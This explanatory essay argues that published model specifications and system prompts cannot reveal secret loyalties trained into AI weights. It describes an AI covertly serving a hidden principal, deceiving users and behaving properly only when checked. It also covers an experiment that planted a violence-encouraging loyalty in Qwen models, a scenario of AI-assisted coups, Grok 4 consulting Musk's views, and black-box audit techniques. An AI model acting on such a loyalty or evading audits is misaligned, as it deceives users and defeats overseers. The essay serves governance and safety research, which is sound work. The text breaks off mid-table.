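# Why publishing specifications and system prompts does not reveal loyalties trained into an AI model's weights

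## What specifications, system prompts and weights are, and what a secret loyalty is

A large language model is a program that continues text. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and the companies behind them publish specifications, which describe how the models should behave. Some also publish system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives when a conversation begins. How a model responds to those instructions, or to anything else, depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set by training that no one can read like a document. A person with access to the training can change the weights so that the model secretly favours somebody. Researchers call this hidden tendency a secret loyalty, and it can exist without any change to the published texts.

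### How training sets the weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers used in the arithmetic that turns input text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Programmers don't choose the weights one by one. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, writes that models are "not explicitly programmed but instead learn from a broad range of data".

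Training starts from random weights. The training code takes a batch of text, computes the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the real text more probable. One such step is an update. If $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ updates, $B_t$ for the batch and $L$ for the model's error on it, the simplest form of the rule is

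$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

For each weight, the gradient $\nabla L$ gives how fast the error would grow if that weight rose a little, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The rule changes the weights by the same arithmetic whether the text is an encyclopedia article or a paragraph that somebody planted.

Pre-training, the first large pass over text, produces a model that can continue almost any passage, including abuse and propaganda. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it further on example conversations and with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, people or other programs score them, and updates to the weights make high-scoring answers more likely. The model's refusals, politeness and tendency to follow instructions come largely from this stage.

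Both stages adjust the same weights, and the finished weights don't record which example caused which change. Planted examples can therefore bias a model's outputs without leaving obvious traces in the final system, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note in *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with AI models.

### What a finished model's answer depends on

A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed from one conversation to the next. Its answer depends on the weights, the system prompt, the user's input and a random draw. The model assigns an answer $y$ the probability $p_\theta(y \mid s, x)$, where $\theta$ is the weights, $s$ is the system prompt and $x$ is the input, including any documents or search results the product fetches. Someone can know $s$ and $x$ exactly without knowing $\theta$.

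The system prompt is text that the operator, the company running the product, places before the user's input to steer the model. According to *System prompts*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, the Claude apps start every conversation with one to supply current information and encourage behaviours such as discussing topics factually. A system prompt can also introduce a bias. For example, a travel company might tell the model to recommend the company's own hotels, and anyone who obtained the prompt could see that line. The operator could remove the instruction by deleting the line, but changing the prompt does not remove a tendency in the weights.

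A model specification is a document in which a developer states how its models are meant to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's specification as "an interface, not an implementation" and says it is written primarily for people, including employees, users and policymakers. Anthropic's specification, *Claude’s Constitution*, is written primarily for the model. Anthropic uses it at various stages of training, and Claude models write training examples from it.

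A specification can be used to train a model as well as to inform human readers. But a developer need not include it in the model's input when people use the model. If the developer leaves it out, the specification can affect an answer only through how training changed the weights.

Training can fail to make a model match its specification even when everyone involved is honest. OpenAI lists several reasons why its production models do not fully match the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a new version of the text or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. No training process covers every situation, and a model can learn to give the right outputs for unintended reasons, then go wrong in new circumstances. Someone could also create a mismatch deliberately by slipping extra examples into post-training, without changing the specification.

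### What makes a loyalty secret

A model is secretly loyal, in the definition of Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. They call that actor the principal. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper from a research organisation, spells out a further condition: someone must have caused the tendency intentionally. (Anthropic's constitution uses "principals" in an unrelated sense, for the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic, operators and users. Here the word always means the hidden beneficiary.)

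The definition leaves out open favouritism. If a developer wrote into its specification that the model should promote the developer's products, critics could read the passage and object, and Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with such loyalties. The definition also leaves out emergent misalignment, in which training produces harmful tendencies that nobody intended. Because a secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary, investigators can list plausible principals and test for each, which they cannot do for a fault that serves no one.

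Whether a bias is a loyalty depends on what the people who trained the model did and intended, which no one can determine from the model's outputs alone. Kwon and colleagues cite a deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was Grok 4, the individual was Elon Musk, and Musk's company xAI described the behaviour as unintended. If xAI's account is right, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty in the sense defined here, but users would have seen the same answers either way.

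An experiment shows how a loyalty gets into the weights. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained one into Qwen-2.5, a family of openly available models, at sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Their principal was a particular politician. The activation condition, meaning the circumstances in which the loyalty shows, was evidence that the user held extreme views which would benefit that politician if acted on. Given such a user, the model was to encourage violence or sabotage. With $\theta$ for the original weights, $\theta'$ for the altered ones, $A$ for the principal and $c$ for the condition, the aim was

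$$p_{\theta'}(\text{output favours } A \mid c) > p_{\theta}(\text{output favours } A \mid c)$$

with the two models behaving almost alike whenever $c$ is absent.

The training set held 60,237 synthetic conversations. The assistant encouraged the user in some and refused in others, either because the user lacked the extreme views or because a different politician stood to gain. Those refusals taught the model when to behave normally. In test conversations that lacked the activation condition, the 7-billion-weight model trained on the full set showed the loyal behaviour 1.5% of the time, compared with 22% for a version trained without the refusals.

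### How widely a loyalty activates and how much it does

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the model acts on the loyalty. It runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker chose in advance to cases where the model continuously assesses whether its situation offers an opening. Action-space breadth is the range of actions the model might take, from one pre-specified action to whatever it judges useful to the principal.

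As an example of a narrow secret loyalty, suppose a shipping firm arranges for a translation model to mistranslate one contract. Whenever a document contains the reference number KV-7731, the model renders "must" as "may" in the penalty clause. For years, it translates everything else correctly for everyone.

A secret loyalty can be broad both in what triggers it and in what it makes the model do. For example, a general-purpose assistant could be loyal to the owner of a conglomerate without needing a password to activate that loyalty. It might rank his company's bid a little higher in a summary for a ministry, omit his lawsuit from a briefing, and give a competitor slightly worse engineering advice. When the gain looks small or a reviewer seems likely to check, it would do the job properly.

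The two cases call for different kinds of search. A tester who never enters KV-7731 will find no fault with the translator. The assistant gives testers far more chances to discover its loyalty, but any one of its choices could pass for an ordinary judgement. A model could also combine the two, for example by giving open-ended help to anyone who types a password.

Lamerton and Roger's models fall between the extremes because a kind of situation activates them and the wording of the response is not fixed. An ordinary backdoor, which ties a fixed trigger to a fixed response, is at the narrow end and is easier to make. In the same study, a fixed-trigger backdoor activated almost every time after fewer than 1,000 training samples, while the loyalty took much longer to install.

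Nobody has publicly demonstrated an assistant like the conglomerate owner's. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but thought that models may develop them in the near future. They add that the attack method may be technically identical for weak and strong models. Poisoned data that gives a weak model a crude bias might lead a stronger one to act strategically for the attacker.

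### Who might install one

An outsider can plant text on the public web or in code repositories and hope that a developer collects it for pre-training. Banerjee and Aarne cite research at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion weights. But the outsider cannot control which text gets through the developer's filters, and it is unclear whether such an indirect method could produce anything as precise as a sophisticated loyalty. Post-training data mostly comes from private sources, but where a developer trains on user feedback, an attacker can prompt the model to give bad answers and then rate them highly.

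A single engineer who works on training is in a much better position, because they can study the data filters and write examples that pass them, or replace the file of weights with one they trained elsewhere. Their access also attracts less attention inside the company than an executive's actions would. An executive may be able to override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review that ought to catch the problem. A state can use any of these routes, by breaking into a developer's network, recruiting an employee or poisoning public data. Its main restraint is the diplomatic damage that discovery would cause. Banerjee and Aarne also count AI systems as possible culprits, since a model that helps to build its successor could tamper with the successor's training.

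Sources disagree about which potential attackers matter most. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, while Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), put the leaders of AI projects first. The rankings differ partly because the first covers attacks on AI systems in general, including plain sabotage, and the second covers who could use a loyalty to take over a country. Who installed a loyalty matters a great deal for verification. The developer is the natural investigator of an outsider or a rogue engineer, and its records are evidence, but those records come from the suspect if the chief executive installed the loyalty.

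### The argument about coups

Forethought argues that anyone seizing power has so far needed other people. Soldiers and officials can refuse, and in established democracies the expectation that they will refuse deters most attempts. AI systems that replace those people remove this check if they obey one person, and secret loyalty is a way to get such systems into institutions that would never knowingly buy them. An AI company's executive need not tamper with a military system directly. Once AI does most of the work of AI development, few human witnesses remain inside the company, and the executive can order the internal models to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation passes the loyalty on until an army deploys a descendant that has passed every security test. This scenario works only if AI surpasses top human experts, militaries deploy it widely, and auditors fall behind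 the developer they audit. In April 2025 Forethought conceded that installing a loyalty in a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult because it would take too much technical labour, but expected automation to remove that obstacle.

### Hashes and commitments

Most proposals for checking where a model came from rely on two cryptographic tools. One is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone can compute a hash in moments, and no one knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

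A commitment is a published value that binds its author to particular data without revealing them. Suppose that on 1 March a developer hashes its list of training examples together with a long random number and publishes the result. In June an inspector receives the list and the number and repeats the calculation. If the developer deleted forty examples in April, the inspector's result will not match the published value. The random number keeps the data private in the meantime, because without it an outsider who could guess the contents could hash each guess and look for a match.

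Neither device tests what a file contains. The developer could have committed to a list with the forty examples still in it, or to a list that it never used for training, and the values in June would still match. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums, which are hashes used this way, and signed checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) as the most promising defence against someone who swaps a clean model for a poisoned one. Comparing hashes would reveal the swap, but not a loyalty that was already in the weights when the developer computed the original hash.

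## What developers publish about intended behaviour, and what the rules require

Few AI developers publish a specification, and not all of those also publish their system prompts. European rules require developers to give both documents to a regulator, US federal agencies may ask vendors about prompts before buying, and California's law on advanced AI doesn't require either document. Publishing these documents makes it easier to find a bias that somebody has written down.

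### Who publishes what

In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, counted only two developers that had published a model specification, OpenAI and Anthropic. Other developers may have published one since his 2026 count, which also depends on what qualifies as a specification. Chan considers the rules Google DeepMind once wrote for its chatbot Sparrow arguably a specification, but it is unclear whether they still apply to the company's models.

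OpenAI's and Anthropic's published specifications have differed in how precisely they describe intended behaviour. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's contains more than 30 principles, each with explanations, examples and exceptions. A chain of command determines which instruction takes priority when two conflict. An earlier version of Anthropic's constitution included an instruction to prefer responses that encouraged freedom, equality and brotherhood, but did not explain it further. It had no principles on how autonomously the model should act. The current version explains its main principles at much greater length.

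Companies also differ in which system prompts they publish. In March 2026, Chan found that xAI published prompts for Grok 4's chat assistant, its assistant on the social network X and its API, the interface through which programmers send requests to the model. Anthropic published the prompts for its web and phone apps. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published none. That month, OpenAI therefore had a public specification but no public prompts, while xAI had published Grok's prompts without a specification. Outsiders have extracted and posted some unpublished prompts, but nobody can be sure the copies are accurate.

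One model can also run under several prompts. Grok 4's chat prompt included an instruction to take a truth-seeking, non-partisan view when a user tried to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question, but its API prompt did not. Businesses that build products on another company's model write their own prompts, so their customers learn little about those products from the developer's published prompt.

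### What publication can expose

If the owner of an AI company wanted its assistant to praise his other businesses, the easiest way would be to add a sentence to the system prompt, which takes effect at once and needs no training. But if the company publishes its prompts, journalists and competitors can find the sentence. The owner could train the preference into the weights instead, but he would need training data, computing power and probably the help of skilled staff. Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 conversations to train a narrow loyalty into fairly small models. Publishing prompts therefore makes favouritism harder to arrange, but doesn't stop a company from training it into the weights.

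A public specification also gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. Without one, a company can answer almost any complaint by claiming it intended the behaviour. OpenAI's specification includes a principle against sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement with the user), and OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. Users who notice a model departing from its specification can report it, and Chan points out that they can also object to the specification itself. A parent who dislikes how a company intends its model to treat children can choose another model or add safeguards.

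Public prompts are especially useful when someone changes one. In July 2025 Grok made frequent antisemitic comments, which Chan attributes to an unauthorised change to its system prompt. xAI now posts Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone can compare versions of a file. If Grok's behaviour shifts, readers can look for a new or missing line, and xAI can reverse a bad edit by restoring the old text. A developer can also undo a change to the weights by returning to an earlier checkpoint, but comparing the two checkpoints shows billions of small numerical differences rather than a readable change in text.

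Publishing a system prompt helps only if the published prompt is the one in use. An employee who secretly edits the live prompt has no reason to update the public copy, and an honest company may forget to. Chan suggests three checks for a regulator: ask the company whether its copy is current, compare it with prompts that outsiders have extracted, and request documents on the company's measures to prevent unauthorised changes. xAI's risk management framework of 20 August 2025, issued weeks after Grok's antisemitic comments, described no such measures. Attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of what a machine has loaded, could let outsiders confirm directly that the published and live prompts match, though it might reduce performance.

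Published prompts are less help in explaining Grok 4's tendency to consult Elon Musk's views, which xAI called unintended. Anyone can search the prompts for an instruction to consult him, which would explain the behaviour. If there is none, the behaviour may have come from an accident of training or from someone's deliberate choice, and the prompts cannot show which.

### The European Union sends specifications to a regulator

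The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published a Code of Practice that companies can follow to meet those duties. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. A model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations falls into that class.

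Under Measure 7.1 of that chapter, a company that signs must provide a specification of how it intends the model to operate. The company has to include:

- the principles that the model should follow
- how the model should prioritise different principles and instructions
- the topics on which it should refuse instructions
- the system prompt

The specification is part of a Model Report, which also describes the model's training method and data in general terms. The company gives this report to the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising such models, by the time it puts the model on the market. The company may redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The company must also send the AI Office any updated report within five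 business days of approving it.

The public is entitled to much less. Measure 10.2 commits signatories to publish a summary of the report only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The European Commission says a published summary must contain high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and of the safety and security measures. Its list does not include the specification or the system prompt, so a company could follow the Code in full without publishing any part of either.

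Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that covers specifications. Meta is not on the list. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act, and the Commission expects it to explain how, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's.

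The Code's legal force comes from the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that from 2 August 2026 the Commission can enforce the rules, with powers that include requesting information, gaining access to models and recalling them. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The possibility of a recall gives a company a much stronger reason to answer the AI Office than a critic on social media.

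How much a specification must cover is open to interpretation. Chan interprets the measure by its purpose, which he takes to be helping the AI Office judge whether a company's safeguards fit the risks. On that reading, a company must describe every intended behaviour that significantly affects systemic risk, in enough detail to settle what the model may do. For example, a rule against helping to build chemical weapons should make clear whether the model can still give general facts about them. The company must also supply the prompts for all its own products that use the model, though probably not the prompts its business customers write. The requirement probably doesn't cover a mild preference for one company's hotels, since that has little effect on systemic risk.

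A serious secret loyalty would be relevant to that risk, but Measure 7.1 covers only what the signatory intends. If a rogue engineer has hidden a loyalty in the weights, the company doesn't intend it and can honestly leave it out. If the chief executive ordered the loyalty, the company would have to disclose it or mislead the AI Office. The duty might deter some executives, because a misleading report would be evidence against them if a colleague later came forward. But the AI Office could not find a concealed loyalty by reading the specification.

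Chan suggests that the AI Office could spot omissions by comparing a specification with the company's advertisements, safety tests and descriptions of how it makes and filters training data. For example, if a company advertises a model's ability to work alone for hours, it presumably has intentions about autonomy and should have written them down. The comparison would catch careless omissions more reliably than deliberate ones, because the company produces all of those documents itself.

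### US federal agencies can ask before they buy

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The instructions for applying them are in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

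The first principle is that models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and the second is that they should be ideologically neutral. Under the second, developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. This comes close to banning one kind of secret loyalty, since a developer that secretly trained a model to favour a politician would break the rule. Favouring a company might not count as ideological, but a model that gave false answers on the company's behalf would breach the first principle.

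The documents that agencies collect are a weak test of either principle. OMB requires them to request four things from a vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which summarises facts such as how the developer trained and tested the model
- guides for users
- a way for users to send feedback on outputs that violate the principles

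This list includes neither specifications nor system prompts. System prompts appear in a second, optional list for agencies that decide they need more information for a particular use. That list also covers training steps that affect factual accuracy, the results of the vendor's own bias tests, changes made to satisfy foreign governments, and any training that took place outside the United States. OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as the weights, where practicable.

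Vendors give the required information to the purchasing agency, and OMB does not require anyone to publish it. Agencies should make the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. A vendor that fixes a biased output when asked can keep the contract, even if nobody finds out why the model produced it.

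Agencies may also struggle to get answers, since many buy models through resellers or as part of larger software products. OMB acknowledges that what these agencies can learn depends on whether the original developer is willing to cooperate. Agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before using an option to extend them. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticised OMB for weak scrutiny of those contracts and for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Self-evaluation is a particular problem for secret loyalties because the vendor may have installed one.

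Agencies have begun to adopt the policy. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) made it mandatory for purchasing across the department, including at the National Nuclear Security Administration. But OMB exempts national security systems, and encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. These systems are among the most important in Forethought's argument about coups. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

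### California and New York focus on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires companies to publish information rather than give it to a buyer. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with the EU's approach, in which companies disclose information directly to regulators. SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the European threshold. When such a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must post a transparency report on its website.

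The statute's text, which appears in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists what the report must contain, including the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and general restrictions on its use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The list does not include a specification or a system prompt. The entry on intended uses concerns what customers may do with the model, so a developer could write "drafting, research and programming" without explaining whether the model should treat rival companies fairly.

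Large developers must also publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. One required topic is relevant to secret loyalties: how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by insiders or outsiders. This applies more to an engineer who swaps one weights file for another than to an executive, who may have the authority to approve the change.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk further limits its reach. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with a chemical weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An assistant that favours one conglomerate in thousands of procurement summaries could do great harm without meeting this definition. Similarly, developers must report unauthorised modification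 of a model's weights as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury, so that clause does not cover tampering discovered before it hurts anyone.

A large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes certain false statements or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The law prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, among others, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. An executive who knew of a dangerous loyalty and published a reassuring risk assessment could therefore expose the company to a penalty, but the Attorney General would first need evidence that the loyalty existed.

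New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes them as aligning the Act with California's law. They also give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, so the department could later require more detailed disclosures.

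The amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amendments also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. For a developer that meets the threshold, a $1 million penalty would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

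### Reporting whether models follow their specifications

None of these rules gives the public both a specification and good evidence that the model follows it. Chan argues that a specification without such evidence could mislead people, who might trust a model that does not follow its specification or avoid one that would have served them well. A company could also respond to public criticism by rewriting the specification without changing the model.

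He distinguishes two kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence comes from watching what a model does, in tests or in ordinary use. Process evidence comes from learning how the developer works, including how it trains the model, who can change the system prompt and who is responsible when the model misbehaves. Developers already publish some of each in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, but the cards have gaps. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model, discussed destructive actions such as deleting data, but included no clear test of whether the model pauses to ask for approval when it should, which OpenAI's specification also covers.

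Chan proposes that, for each behaviour in the specification, developers report a test result in the system card or explain why there is none. Where a broad principle contains several narrower ones, developers would report on each separately. For honesty, for example, they would give separate results for avoiding lies and for expressing uncertainty.

Testing would continue after release, because some faults appear only in real use. For example, safeguards can weaken over extremely long conversations, which tests with only short exchanges would miss. Developers would therefore regularly publish figures from deployed models while protecting users' privacy. Human reviewers could not grade so many outputs against a long specification, and researchers have only begun to study whether software can do it reliably.

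When a model seriously violated its specification, the developer would publish an account of what happened, how it investigated and fixed the fault, and what it changed to prevent another. Collecting these accounts in one place would help readers distinguish an isolated mistake from a pattern. Investigators could learn little from one report of a biased answer, but if five reports in a year described answers favouring the same company, they would have a principal to test for.

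The process reports would describe what the developer plans to do and what it has done. Chan's examples include naming an employee responsible for adherence to the specification, explaining how the specification influences training data, and telling staff when they may blow the whistle on serious violations. A developer could also describe how it intends to audit training data for secret loyalties. If a later report showed that the audit never took place, outsiders could ask why.

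Process evidence is the more promising kind for finding a hidden loyalty because it concerns how the weights were produced, but it is also harder to check. An outsider can test with a prompt whether the model lies, but can't confirm that an audit described in a report happened. Chan accepts that developers could misrepresent their work or make honest mistakes, and that the most informative details, such as how they generate training data, may be too commercially valuable to publish.

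It isn't obvious what a score of 95% for adherence to a specification means, or whether a model at 98% is meaningfully better. A low score may reflect a difficult goal rather than a careless developer. Two companies' scores may not be comparable even if both claim to measure honesty. Publishing the scores could also make specifications worse, because a developer can raise its score by making a principle vague or deleting one that its model often breaks.

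Chan concedes that a published specification is unlikely to disclose a secret loyalty, and that following it therefore does not guarantee that a model has none. A specification can still contain general rules, such as a ban on deceiving users, that a model with a secret loyalty would break whenever it lied to users for its principal. An evaluator could catch the model breaking such a rule without knowing about the loyalty, but only if the test happened to meet the loyalty's activation condition and the lie was plain enough to recognise.

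## Why a trained loyalty need not show in the documents or in tests against them

### One set of documents fits many sets of weights

A model with weights $\theta$, given the system prompt $s$ and the input $x$, produces the answer $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x, s, \theta)$. A company that publishes its system prompt tells the world $s$. Its specification describes what it wants $\theta$ to do, but neither text contains the value of $\theta$. Many different sets of weights could sit behind the same two documents, and for some inputs they will behave differently:

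$$p(y \mid x, s, \theta_1) \neq p(y \mid x, s, \theta_2)$$

Suppose a ministry asks an assistant to rank three equally good bids for a bridge. An assistant with weights $\theta_1$ ranks each bid first a third of the time. An assistant with weights $\theta_2$ ranks one conglomerate's bid first 45% of the time. Both have a prompt that asks for accurate answers and a published specification that asks for impartial ones. The assistant with $\theta_2$ violates its specification, but nobody can tell from reading the specification which assistant the ministry has bought.

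Having the weights would not be enough to determine whether the model has a trained loyalty either. Someone who has $\theta$ can compute the model's answer to any input, but they cannot try every input. If a model's vocabulary holds 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible inputs of just 100 tokens.

The same weights can behave differently under different system prompts. A loyalty might activate only when the prompt identifies the customer as a defence ministry, so outsiders who test the model under the developer's published prompt would never see it. An operator can also sometimes hold back a tendency in the weights by adding a line to the prompt, as xAI tried to do with Grok 4 in July 2025.

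### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Within days of xAI's release of Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving its own. The computer scientist Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, demanding a one-word answer and not mentioning Musk. Grok's displayed reasoning included the remark that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok then searched the social network X for Musk's posts about the conflict and answered "Israel".

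The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches on abortion, the First Amendment and US immigration, but none for a question about the best type of mango. On New York's mayoral election, Grok found that Musk's latest posts didn't mention the race. It then considered whether one candidate's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision", according to AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*.

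Small changes made the behaviour disappear. When another user asked about Israel and Palestine, Grok instead searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", Grok ran several searches and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments from each side. A tester who used that wording would have missed the behaviour.

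Willison got the system prompt by asking Grok for it. Its instructions for controversial questions were to search for sources representing all parties and to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Another line allowed politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Neither the prompt nor the instructions for the search tool, which Grok also printed, mentioned Musk. A model can misreport its own prompt, but The Decoder also reported that Grok's prompt contained no instruction to consider Musk's opinions.

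xAI gave its explanation on 15 July, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes at length. When someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But it knew that it was Grok 4, built by xAI, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. Willison had guessed much the same four days earlier. If this is right, the behaviour came from what the weights did with a fact about the model's origin, which the prompt supplied in its opening line. Nobody reading "You are Grok 4 built by xAI" would have taken it for an instruction to consult the owner.

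xAI first changed Grok's prompt. By 13 July it had added a note that forming preferences from the public statements of Grok's developers was not the desired policy, and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later it added an instruction to answer from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. By promising to fix the model, xAI in effect admitted that the prompt was not the whole cause.

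xAI's published prompts were not a complete record either. By 12 July the company had blamed a line in the system prompt for Grok's antisemitic posts. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts, which xAI was updating by hand.

Grok 4 therefore favoured Musk's opinions without disclosure to its users. xAI had not published a system card when it launched the model, as Fast Company Middle East noted, and Fortune (2025) reported a complaint from the researcher Samuel Marks that Grok was showing undocumented behaviours after release. But the logs and prompts don't show whether anyone at xAI wanted this. Willison thought there was a good chance that the behaviour was unintended. The visible logs support his view, since someone hiding a loyalty would probably not let the model print its searches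 for Musk's posts, but this is a guess about how careful that person would be. A record of what xAI trained the model on would be much better evidence.

The logs are also the only reason the discovery was so quick. Without them, Willison would have seen only Grok's answer, "Israel", which plenty of people would give, and would have had nothing to connect it with Musk.

In November 2025, The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* collected posts in which the version of Grok that replies publicly on X rated Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and funnier than the comedian Jerry Seinfeld. In a private chat, Grok rated James's physique above Musk's. xAI had updated the published prompts three days earlier, and they included an instruction not to rely on beliefs stated by Musk. The reporter found nothing in the prompts that clearly explained the flattery.

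According to VentureBeat, identical questions about Bill Gates or other figures often drew far more critical answers. Swapping the name is a rough version of a matched control, in which a tester changes one detail and keeps everything else the same. People tend to post their most striking screenshots, so these comparisons were far from a proper trial. But the method is good because it can expose favouritism without anyone deciding what a perfectly fair answer would be.

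### The chance of meeting a rare loyalty in random tests

Anyone who distrusts the documents can test the model against its specification by asking it thousands of questions and looking for answers that break the rules. This works very well for a fault that appears in one conversation out of a hundred.

Now suppose that a loyalty is active in a share $q$ of conversations, and that a tester draws $n$ conversations at random from the same mix. Each one misses the loyalty with probability $1-q$, and all of them miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. The chance of meeting it at least once is

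$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If the loyalty is active in one conversation in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of meeting it.

| Share of conversations in which the loyalty is active | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests | 1,000,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

A tester needs roughly $3/q$ conversations for a 95% chance of meeting the activation condition at least once, which is three million in the rarest case here. At that rate, a service that handled 50 million conversations a day would meet the condition about 50 times a day, so the principal would benefit often from a loyalty that the testers will probably never see.

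The real chance of detection is lower, because a model may not act on its loyalty every time the condition is present, and a tester may not recognise it when it does. If the model acts on it 70% of the time and the tester spots half of those cases, the 1% chance falls to about 0.35%. Some conditions, such as the number of a contract that doesn't exist yet, can't come up in random testing at all.

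A good guess about whom the loyalty serves or what activates it can improve testers' odds more than a large number of random questions. If they suspect that it serves a particular politician, they can write test conversations about him in which the user is someone who might be useful to him. If this raises the share of tests that activate the loyalty to one in ten, 50 tests have a 99.5% chance of activating it at least once.

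Broad loyalties pose a different problem, because they are always active but each act looks innocent. If an assistant ranked the conglomerate's bid first 36% of the time when 33% would be fair, a tester would need about 4,000 rankings with the conglomerate's name on the bid and another 4,000 with a different name to detect the gap with reasonable confidence. The developer could then reply that the conglomerate has a better record of finishing bridges on time, and the tester would have to show that this doesn't account for the gap.

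### How much it helps auditors to know what they are looking for

In their May 2026 study, Lamerton and Roger measured how useful such guesses are. They audited the three models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, in which they had planted a loyalty to a politician. All the audits were black-box, meaning the auditor saw only what the model wrote, not its internal workings. They repeated the audits at five levels of auditor knowledge, from knowing only that models can have hidden objectives to knowing both the principal and the activation condition.

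At each level they ran five fixed tests:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the first words of the model's answer, so that it has to continue from a partial confession
- doing the same in a scratchpad that the model might treat as private
- removing the chat format and letting the model continue a sentence about its secret loyalty
- letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own

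They also used Petri, an AI agent that audits another model by holding long conversations with it.

| What the auditor knew | Detection by the fixed tests | Petri's audits |
|---|---|---|
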